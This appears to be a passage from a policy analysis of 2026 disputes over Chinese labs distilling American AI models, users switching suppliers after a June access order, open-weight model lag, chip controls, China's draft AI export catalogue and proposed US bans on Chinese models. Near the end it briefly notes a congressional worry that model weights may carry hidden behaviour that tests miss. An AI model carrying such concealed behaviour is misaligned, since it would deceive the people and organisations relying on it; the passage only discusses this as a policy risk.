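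In its 23 February announcement, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, to three Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

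The White House took up the complaint in a memo of 23 April, accusing mostly Chinese actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department asked diplomats in a cable to raise the issue with foreign governments, TechRadar reports.

In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign yet. The news aggregator ThreatCluster gives the letter's figures as nearly 29 million exchanges and about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's September report raised the total for Alibaba and added other companies. Because the totals cover periods of very different lengths, the last column shows daily averages, counting May to July as 92 days.

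| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

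DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate is more than three times as high. The total is also far larger than the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. DeepSeek may have expanded its activity that much, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it. Anthropic may also be counting different things, since it says DeepSeek was now forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude.

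These are Anthropic's own figures, and nobody outside the company has verified them. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence from network addresses, technical records and other signs, in some cases with confirmation from industry partners. It claims that it traced some records to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That would be strong evidence if an independent investigator could examine it, but Anthropic has published only its conclusions. The records contain personal data, and the accused could learn from them how Anthropic identified them.

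Anthropic also has interests at stake. It competes with these companies, has long supported chip export controls, and was preparing to go public when it published the September report. The figures are best read as one side's account, though these interests don't make them wrong.

The 8 September advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency comes closest to outside support. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and list the American models each company allegedly targeted. They say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that Beijing directed them. The advisory is not clearly independent of the American developers' claims, because some of its information may have come from them. Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical evidence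 with the authorities.

None of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not reply to CNBC either. The Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China's Commerce Ministry said there was "no factual or legal basis" for the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions on Chinese companies that distil American models, according to KEYT.

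A fuller defence appears in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute. He calls distillation a common industry technique and says Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge, because Anthropic objects to the false accounts and the missing permission. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime and other companies.

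### How much distillation contributes

The size of the accounts' traffic is easier to dispute than its effect. In February Anthropic claimed that the accused laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The three agencies went further, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. They also disputed DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for about $5.6 million, saying the figure leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

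No published figure supports either claim about how much of the progress came from copying. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector. Exchange counts show how often a laboratory used Claude, not how much its model improved as a result. Some of the exchanges were also not training data. Alibaba allegedly used Claude to help build its research software, Zhipu used it to grade and clean data, and Moonshot and DeepSeek used it to answer their customers.

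Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation substantially improved a model's programming and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected. It also reports that a distilled model could gain dangerous biological or hacking skills from exchanges that contained little about those subjects. Its report doesn't describe the experiments in enough detail for anyone to check them. Even if confirmed, the results would show that distillation can have these effects but wouldn't establish what it did for Kimi or Qwen, which is the question in dispute.

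To settle that, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American models' answers and compare the results. Only the accused companies could do this for their own models, and they have no reason to publish what they find. Outsiders could roughly estimate the size of the effect by running the experiment on open-weight models.

Distillation probably helps Chinese AI developers, but the public evidence so far does not show that it is the core of Chinese AI development. Companies do not usually pay for millions of exchanges, or run thousands of false accounts to get them, unless the answers are worth something. But a laboratory still needs researchers, computing power and a capable model of its own to make much use of the answers.

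When DeepSeek produced a strong model cheaply, many people concluded that export controls had failed because Chinese engineers could do without the best chips. Anthropic replies that the progress came partly from American models and that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so the controls remain worthwhile. This argument is in some tension with Anthropic's claim that distillation costs a fraction of what independent development would. If that claim is right, a laboratory with a limited supply of chips can get further by copying than by working alone, and a chip cap is less effective unless developers can also protect their models' answers.

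## Turning to other suppliers when access is cut

A laboratory that reaches Claude through a reseller still depends on Anthropic, which can close the account. If the laboratory switches to another developer's model, Anthropic cannot cut off its access, and the laboratory normally breaks no rule.

### Why users switch

Users lose little by switching to a model that is nearly as good, and much corporate work does not need the best one. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Companies were already moving to Chinese models for the price, so a rise in the use of those models after a ban is not all due to the ban.

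Switching also takes work, though little on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of competing models through one connection. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found in *State of AI*, a study partly written by OpenRouter staff, that new open-weight models could win substantial traffic there within weeks, and took this as a sign that switching is easy. But a hospital that has spent months testing one model for a particular job would have to test the replacement too.

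Switching to a cheaper model can also save less than its price suggests. Developers pay by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an online study of the June shutdown, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens in a comparison where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used 16,000. If a model charges a sixth as much per token but uses 2.6 times as many, the customer's bill falls by a little over half rather than by five-sixths.

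Some users switch suppliers because they fear losing access again. The net-denial formula leaves this out because it counts only what a rule blocks at the time. The June order blocked nothing once Commerce lifted it, but a foreign company could still decide that relying on an American model was too risky.

### Announcements after the June order

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes three product launches in June as deliberate responses to the order. The dates only partly support this.

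By one account, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and resell it. NVIDIA's software catalogue dates the downloadable weights to 16 June, four days after the order. On either date, Z.ai had no time to train a model in response, though it could choose when to publish and how to advertise. The *GLM 5.2 FP8* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, advertises "no regional limits, technical access without borders".

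By the same account, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day after Z.ai did. IplanRIO, the city's technology company, made it by further training Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, according to the model's description, *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*. The city had already presented a family of six open models on 2 April, ten weeks before the order (Rio de Janeiro City Hall, 2026), so the shutdown did not start the programme, though it may have drawn more attention to the June model.

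In Japan, Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", but a company spokesperson called the timing "entirely coincidental", according to The Next Web's *A Tokyo startup and a Beijing security firm just launched AI tools* (2026). Fugu is a small model that sends parts of a task to other companies' larger models and combines the answers. If one supplier cuts it off, it can use the others. However, Sakana compares Fugu's scores with those of the models it uses, and these published comparisons include American models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An order covering all the leading American models would probably make Fugu much weaker. Sakana plans to add more open models and models of its own, which would reduce that risk.

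The Beijing security company 360 announced a tool for finding software flaws and claimed it could rival Mythos. The company says the tool has found 3,432 flaws, 105 of which Chinese authorities have confirmed. Reuters could not verify this.

Allied governments mostly talked about building national AI. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* reports that even Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, America's closest intelligence partners, lost access, which strengthened the case for relying less on American models. India was debating a $5 billion fund for the purpose. Digital Watch also notes that training a frontier model takes chips, data centres, skilled people and money that few countries have. American limits on chip exports could therefore stop an ally from replacing an American model with its own.

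Adapting an open-weight model is cheaper. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen. Countries that build on Qwen depend on its Chinese developer for future versions, but nobody can withdraw the weights they have already downloaded. They may have to wait longer for the next version if China adopts its draft limits on releasing weights.

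### What users did

*Quantitative Analysis* provides the best available measure of switching in June, a count of OpenRouter traffic. It concludes that Anthropic lost share mainly to Z.ai. The table gives shares of the tokens users sent to models, with some developers combined.

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
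| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

The Chinese developers already had two-thirds of the traffic before the order, and their combined share did not rise after it. Z.ai's gain roughly matched the combined loss of the other four. Because the shares do not track individual customers, some users may have moved from Claude to GLM-5.2 while others moved from DeepSeek to smaller developers. But the figures show no sign of a general move from American to Chinese models.

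Anthropic's own loss was also modest. Its traffic fell from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of the order to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, still more than the roughly 4.6 trillion in the week before Fable 5 came out. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers depended on it, and Anthropic's older models still worked.

The same study's daily figures show that Z.ai's older model, GLM-5.1, was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2 per cent of the total, so Z.ai did not start from zero. The eight developers' shares add up to almost exactly 100 per cent in the first two weeks, which suggests that the weekly count left out less popular models. Z.ai would also have gained users from a strong new release even if Fable 5 had stayed available.

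### How much of the market is Chinese

Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61 per cent of use among its top models in 2026. In OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), with data to 15 September, seven of the ten most used models are Chinese, and they processed 72 per cent of the ten models' tokens. These figures include Chinese models whether or not their weights are open.

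The September calculation covers only the top ten models, not the whole market, and it omits all of Anthropic's traffic because no Anthropic model was in the top ten. Aubakirova and colleagues counted every model and found that Chinese open-weight ones averaged 13 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in the year to November 2025, with a peak of nearly 30 per cent. Use has grown since then, but part of the difference between the two figures comes from which models they count.

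OpenRouter is also an unusual sample. Its users are largely software developers who want to choose among models, and its rankings exclude anything customers buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Judging by billing addresses, more than half of its usage in 2025 came from outside the United States. But its chief operating officer, Chris Clark, said that Chinese open-weight models are "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms", according to Dataconomy. Agentic flows are automated tasks in which a model carries out many steps by itself, which uses a lot of tokens. American firms using cheap Chinese models for this work have not been cut off from American ones.

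Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, looked at scientific papers that each used a single family of language models. After adjusting for other differences between papers, he estimates that in 2026 Chinese open-weight models appeared in 37.1 per cent of papers with authors at Chinese institutions and 9.2 per cent of those with no visible link to China. Other open-weight models appeared in 15.0 and 18.5 per cent, respectively. This pattern is consistent with American companies' country limits pushing Chinese researchers towards Chinese models, but familiarity and language could also produce it.

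Download counts suggest that the shift began well before June 2026. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese open models from Hugging Face by March 2026, against 723 million for American ones. Chinese models had taken the lead in the summer of 2025, before any American order limited access to a model. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, because an automated test may fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a company serving millions of people may download a large one once.

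### From months behind to the value of q

Researchers usually measure how many months open-weight models trail closed ones, rather than q, the quality of the substitute in the net-denial formula.

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, estimated that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so by this measure open models were not catching up.

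Other comparisons produce different estimates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. A single average can badly understate the lag in the specific ability a government is worried about.

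These estimates tell a rule-maker when a substitute will arrive, but its value depends on the user's work. One way to express this is:

**q = 1 − v**

Here v is the share of the work's value that depends on abilities the substitute lacks. An investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' queries. If every query is worth the same, v is 0.05 and q is 0.95. If the hardest 5 per cent of queries account for 40 per cent of the value, v is 0.4 and q is 0.6. With the other invented numbers from the first section, net denial is 22.5 units in the first case and 40 in the second.

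Two models can rank in opposite orders even on tests of similar skills. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 by 34.3 per cent to 30.7 on a test of training other models. On a test of writing business documents, Fable 5 scored 1,587 and GLM-5.2 scored 1,266 on the Elo scale. Under the standard Elo formula, that gap means a judge would prefer GLM-5.2's document about 14 per cent of the time.

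The lag matters most when a task has a fixed difficulty. Suppose only closed models can find a certain kind of software flaw. For someone who only needs to find such flaws, the restriction causes a delay: q is close to 0 until an open model can find them too, perhaps four to eight months later, and then rises close to 1. But if someone is competing against people with the newest model, as a bank defending its network might be, the substitute stays several months behind and q may never reach 1.

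The lag can also change quickly. Axios notes that ten weeks after Amodei's estimate, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on important tests. In September it still trailed Fable 5 overall, by 43.8 to 49.7 on the Artificial Analysis index, as listed by OpenRouter. The same list has two scores for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, 53.4 and 45.4. The higher score would put it level with the best American model on the list, so the size of the gap between China and the United States depends heavily on which score is right.

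### Chinese-made chips

A Chinese developer that cannot buy American chips can use Huawei's Ascend processors. According to Tom's Hardware, GLM-5.2 shows that a developer can produce a frontier-class open model entirely on Chinese hardware, although each Huawei chip still does less work than an Nvidia chip. Huawei claims that 1,000 Ascend chips handled a late stage of training for DeepSeek V4. Tom's Hardware treats this claim with caution, and a late training stage on 1,000 chips is a much smaller job than training a frontier model from scratch.

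A buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, if it can get enough. Suppose a rule blocks 100,000 H100s, and Chinese factories can supply the same buyers with 50,000 chips that each do 40 per cent as much work. Those chips replace 20,000 H100s, a fifth of the number blocked. Doubling the factories' output would help as much as doubling each chip's performance, although twice as many chips need more electricity and more connections between them. A good Chinese chip therefore does little to weaken an export control if factories can make it only in small numbers.

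Washington has also allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the H200 is better than the Chinese chips that China's laboratories could get, but Beijing discouraged them from buying it because it wanted them to buy Chinese chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as evidence that China is not racing to build the most capable AI at any cost.

Beijing's discouragement of H200 purchases is also evidence that the laboratories wanted the chip, since there would otherwise have been no need to discourage them. China's policy now has part of the effect of an American export control on these sales, so attributing the missing H200s to American limits would overstate what those limits denied.

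### Did denial slow Chinese developers or spur them?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls backfired. They write that three years of tightening limits on chips and chipmaking equipment created no lasting gap, and that Chinese models are now at or near the frontier at a fraction of the cost. They suggest that the limits forced China to build cheap, open and self-sufficient AI, which it then gave away. In their view, the June order gave foreign customers a reason to want that AI.

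The timing fits their argument but doesn't establish the cause, because the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls. Europe's main AI developers faced no comparable limits on buying American chips, yet Lambert and Brand found that the European share of newly adapted open models fell from 58 per cent in January 2024 to 4 per cent in February 2026, while China's rose to 70 per cent. This suggests that access to chips alone did not decide who gained ground. China's developers may have done well because of their engineers, funding or willingness to publish weights, with the controls helping or hurting only slightly.

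The popularity of Chinese models is also weak evidence for the argument, because customers choose them largely for price. A model can handle many cheap requests while remaining months behind the frontier.

The stronger evidence suggests that China still lacks enough good chips of its own. Its companies have rented advanced chips in foreign data centres, and buyers in China have obtained others through illegal diversion. They would have little reason to take that trouble if the domestic supply were adequate. The remaining gap in model quality is weaker evidence of a shortage. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, put Chinese models 20 to 30 per cent behind American ones in basic ability, but he didn't attribute the gap to chips. He also sells a Chinese alternative to Mythos, so he might want his country to feel behind.

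A shortage of chips can lead engineers to find methods that need less computing power, as farmers who lost immigrant workers in the 1920s bought machinery. But when a Chinese laboratory publishes a way to train a model with half the computing power, American developers can use it too, and they have more chips to use it on. The shortage helps China catch up only if its laboratories keep their methods private or use them better than their rivals do.

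The controls have probably slowed the development of Chinese models while helping Chinese chipmakers. A chip shortage affects laboratories immediately, but a chip industry takes years to build, so the help to chipmakers could matter more later. Some of that help also comes from Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips, which might have continued without American controls.

Several events could help separate the two explanations:

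| What to compare | If controls mainly slow developers | If controls mainly spur them |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese laboratories that lose rented foreign chips after February 2027, and those that never rented | The first group falls behind | The first group soon recovers on Chinese chips |
| Laboratories allowed to buy H200s, and similar ones using Huawei chips | H200 buyers improve faster | Little difference |
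| Ability gained per unit of computing power, in China and at foreign developers with similar budgets but no limits | About the same | Higher in China |

None of these comparisons would be a perfect experiment. For example, a government may give the best chips to its best laboratory, which would have pulled ahead anyway. The first comparison is the most promising because an outside deadline causes the loss. BIS will learn from licence applications which data centres served large Chinese customers, but only the laboratories know how much of those centres' computing power went into each model.

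## Limits set by the developer's country

As Chinese models have spread abroad, China and the United States have started to control AI based on the developer's country. Since October 2026, China has required its companies to register before exporting certain AI technology. US lawmakers want to keep Chinese models out of government work. Both efforts are harder to enforce once someone else retrains a model and renames it.

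### A draft catalogue and a duty already in force

China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48 on 16 October 2026, including a draft that would add 40 technologies to the national catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and exporters need a licence for a restricted one. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six AI entries as prohibited and 17 as restricted.

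The ministries took comments until 15 November. On 1 December, *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a note by the Korean law firm Yulchon, still described the final scope as undecided. The new entries therefore do not yet require anyone to get a licence.

The other part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect the same day. Until the revised catalogue replaces the old one, companies must register before exporting any of the 40 technologies. This includes exports they had begun but not finished. According to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), they must report the technology's sender, recipient, destination, purpose and approximate value. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found no earlier revision of the catalogue with an interim duty like this. In its view, Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license.

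A social media channel run by the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week, then released open weights and licensed technology abroad, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. State media have an interest in making the procedure look easy.

The Commerce Ministry says the revision is routine and targets no country, but the catalogue's history makes that a little hard to accept. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), Beijing added algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its US assets. The 2025 revision added battery manufacturing, which CSET, in *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), takes as a sign that China believes it leads the world in that field.

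### Three tests for a restricted model

The draft covers the "core technology" of large models, which includes their weights, source code, architecture and methods for training or running them faster. An exporter would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests.

| Test | Chinese models that meet it |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 training operations | None released by 20 October 2026; the largest used about 2 × 10^25 |
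| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four since mid-2024, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
| In the global top ten at the time of export | Depends on the ranking |

The counts in the table are ChinaTalk's, based on Epoch AI's data. The computing test uses the same threshold as the January 2025 American control on model weights. No model meets it yet, because that would take five times as much computing power as any Chinese developer has used so far.

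The size test catches more because of how Chinese laboratories build their models. Parameters are the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. In a "mixture of experts" design, the model uses only a small fraction of them for each token. A common rule of thumb for training is:

**operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens**

One of the four large models is called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which by the usual convention means it has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them for each token. If its developer trained it on 35 trillion tokens, an invented figure, training would take about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Training a model that used all 2.4 trillion parameters for every token would take about 5 × 10^26 operations on the same data, five times the threshold. The computing test alone would not cover most of the models the ministry seems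 to care about.

A developer can also stay under the size threshold by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters. That may come to mean giving up much larger models, since Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion.

The top-ten test is the vaguest. The draft refers to rankings by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, but doesn't name any. It lists overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency as possible measures. If the ministry accepted OpenRouter's usage list, the seven Chinese models in September's top ten would all qualify, including cheap ones far behind the frontier. A company could also sign a contract while its model ranked eleventh, then need a licence because the model had entered the top ten by the delivery date. But a model that nobody outside the company has tried has no public ranking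 when it is first released.

Other entries depend on training data. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as services among the prohibited technologies. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class, need a licence unless that data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total and the developer meets certain safety conditions. If the ministry counts by tokens, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens could include up to 30 billion tokens of important data under this exception.

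The draft would also prohibit exports of AI technology that writes and disguises malicious code to attack critical systems, and of high-performance agents for defence or core government systems. It would require licences for tools that find software flaws, certain AI and memory chip designs, and methods of linking more than 10,000 AI chips.

### Why use through an API stays outside

ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the Commerce Ministry's answers to questions about the draft, given on the day it came out. The ministry said the main question is whether restricted technology moves out of China. A foreign customer who sends requests to a model hosted in Hangzhou gets answers but never holds the weights, so no restricted technology has left the country.

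| How a restricted model reaches people abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on the customer's own device | Outside the controls |
| Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Weights delivered to a foreign customer | Export; licence needed |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence available |
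| Weights already public | Outside the controls |

This resembles the Bureau of Industry and Security's old advice on remote use but differs greatly from the June order, which treated use of Fable 5 as an export.

The exemption for APIs also fits the protection of Chinese technology better than it fits the ministry's stated aims of keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and other malicious groups and keeping AI under human control. A hacker can misuse a model through an API as easily as through a downloaded copy, at least until the developer notices. ChinaTalk likewise classes the controls on frontier models as mainly about intellectual property. However, the ministry's answer mentions only restricted models, so the exemption may not cover prohibited models offered through an API.

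The term "lightweight" is another weak point because the ministry has not defined it in detail. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies not to rely on the label alone. A developer could compress a large model only slightly, install it on a customer's powerful workstation and call the result lightweight.

The effect on open-weight releases depends largely on how automatic the licence is in practice. The ministry promises clearance more or less on filing. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says the practical meaning is unclear and that new paperwork could delay or prevent deals with foreign cloud providers. Even if approval is almost immediate, the licence requirement would allow the ministry to start refusing applications later.

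### Companies that move abroad

A company must register when it sells listed technology abroad, when it lets someone abroad use technology that is in China, or when a foreign entity becomes the owner or actual controller of such technology. The ministry can add other cases.

ChinaTalk links the change of owner or controller to the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta signed a deal to buy it. Beijing still claimed authority over the company despite the move. China's Commerce Ministry reviewed the purchase, its economic planning agency led a security review, and the parties had to undo the deal.

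The new controls only require registration for now, but in ChinaTalk's view they would let Beijing require a licence for a similar deal and would stop companies from escaping Chinese jurisdiction by moving their headquarters. That is probably right for a company that keeps its laboratory in Beijing and adds a parent company in Singapore. It is less certain for one that has already moved everything, because the wording covers technology "in China". The ministry would then have to object to the original move, which may have happened before the duty to register existed.

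It is also unclear how much foreign influence counts as control. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) lists minority investments among the open questions. For example, a foreign fund with 30 per cent of the shares and a veto over the budget might or might not be an "actual controller".

The Chinese case for the ownership rule is that American policy has been pulling companies out of China. An executive order of August 2023 restricted US investment in Chinese AI, and Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* says some American funds then required the companies they had invested in to leave China. A leading maker of AI video software, which the newspaper does not name, closed its Shenzhen company and moved its whole team and technology to the United States. The newspaper is state-run and treats the episode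 as part of a campaign of forced technology transfer. That label is debatable, but the restrictions do give companies that want American money a reason to stop being Chinese.

Such a company must now satisfy two governments. If its ultimate parent is in Singapore, it may pass the American headquarters test and be able to buy advanced chips, but China still requires it to register the transfer of its own technology. Registration can do little about engineers who emigrate with what they know.

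### American bans on Chinese models

The firmest ban in the United States covers one developer, DeepSeek. A Department of Homeland Security order that became public in October 2026 excludes DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* and Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The Commerce Department and the Navy had banned it earlier. These bans do not stop private companies from using DeepSeek's models for their own business.

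Several proposals go further.

| Measure | What it would cover | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal agencies' use of models from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Introduced June 2025 |
| General Services Administration clause | Contractors' use of "American AI systems" | Draft, as of April 2026 |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Sanctions on Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models | Proposed April 2026 |
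| House committees' recommendations | All Chinese-developed models in federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure | Published 20 November 2026 |

According to TechRadar's *New bill could see DeepSeek and Chinese AI models banned*, the No Adversarial AI Act would have a federal council publish a list of banned models, with exemptions for purposes such as research. The Model Theft Act would instead penalise developers for their actions, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, but only developers in two countries could be penalised.

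Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then control both chambers, so the two Republican chairmen behind the November recommendations will lose their chairmanships. Proposals for limits based on the developer's country may survive, because the No Adversarial AI Act had leading sponsors from both parties.

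### The arguments over a ban

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China spent seven months on a joint investigation. Their chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and taxpayers later paid billions of dollars to remove it.

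The comparison is only partly convincing, because a carrier has to replace equipment tower by tower, while a company that rents Kimi through a marketplace can often change models with little work. It fits better where a company has built a product on a Chinese model. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its Composer 2 model by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. To do so, it would have to repeat much of that training on another base model.

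The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways ordinary tests don't detect. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this "a bit handwavy" because any AI system might have hard-to-find security problems. He points out that the companies the committees questioned were already taking precautions. DoorDash, the delivery company, for example, said it treats everything a model produces or proposes to do as untrusted.

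A ban on everything a Chinese company has developed also combines two different risks, that the company will receive users' data and that the model's weights may contain hidden behaviour. DeepSeek receives any confidential plans a civil servant types into its own app, but it receives nothing if an American cloud company runs the same weights in Ohio. Airbnb said it used Chinese models only through approved providers based in the United States, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. That arrangement addresses the first risk but does nothing about any hidden behaviour in the weights.

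Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that a general ban might also violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because the models are freely available online. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security thought the administration might hesitate to hurt start-ups that depend on the models. Both preferred procurement rules for companies that do business with the government, and published findings about security risks. China's embassy in London dismissed the State Department's claim that Chinese models spread Communist Party ideology as baseless and malicious.

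Price is the practical obstacle, because American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. On OpenRouter, 60 per cent of American token requests in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees accept that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative and recommend a national programme to build one, with public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Uren thinks this is the best idea in their report. A ban without a substitute would probably mostly raise costs for companies that follow it.

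### Whose model is a retrained model?

If the government banned "PRC-developed" models, a federal contractor whose programmers use Composer 2 would need to know whether the ban covered it. Moonshot trained the base model in China, Anysphere retrained it in America, and SpaceX has owned Anysphere since August 2026. The term "PRC-developed" doesn't specify which of these facts determines the model's origin.

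| Model | Developer of the base | Last substantial change | Current owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, run unchanged by an American cloud company | China | China | China |
| Composer 2 | China | United States | United States |
| Rio de Janeiro's Rio 3.5 Open, built on Qwen | China | Brazil | Brazil |
| American open-weight model retrained by a Chinese company | United States | China | China |

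The second column of results assumes that each retraining was substantial, which is exactly what the parties would argue about.

**Developer of the base model.** This rule is hardest on companies that retrain Chinese models, and it leads them to hide the base. Rio's published description names Qwen, but a company that keeps its weights private can keep quiet about its base. Comparing answers, as Zhang and colleagues did with resellers, may not expose the base, because further training changes the answers. A company could also distill the Chinese model's abilities into an American base, so that the new weights would descend from an American model even though much of the ability came from China. Under the last row of the table, a Chinese company could also pass off its own work as American by starting from American weights.

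Distillation makes this rule especially awkward for the House committees, which say that much of China's progress rests on abilities taken from American models. Even if they are right, a model that started from Chinese weights still counts as Chinese under the rule, however much of its ability was distilled from Claude.

**Last substantial change.** Companies would look for the least work that qualifies, as they do under rules of origin for goods. A government might set the minimum as a share of the computing power used to train the base model. Suppose the base model took 2 × 10^25 operations and the rule requires another 5 per cent, or 10^24. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 1,000 H100s would finish in about a month. The company could use that month for training that barely alters the model, and the result would still count as American. A test of how much the model's behaviour changed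 would be harder to satisfy with wasted computing, but someone would have to decide which behaviour matters.

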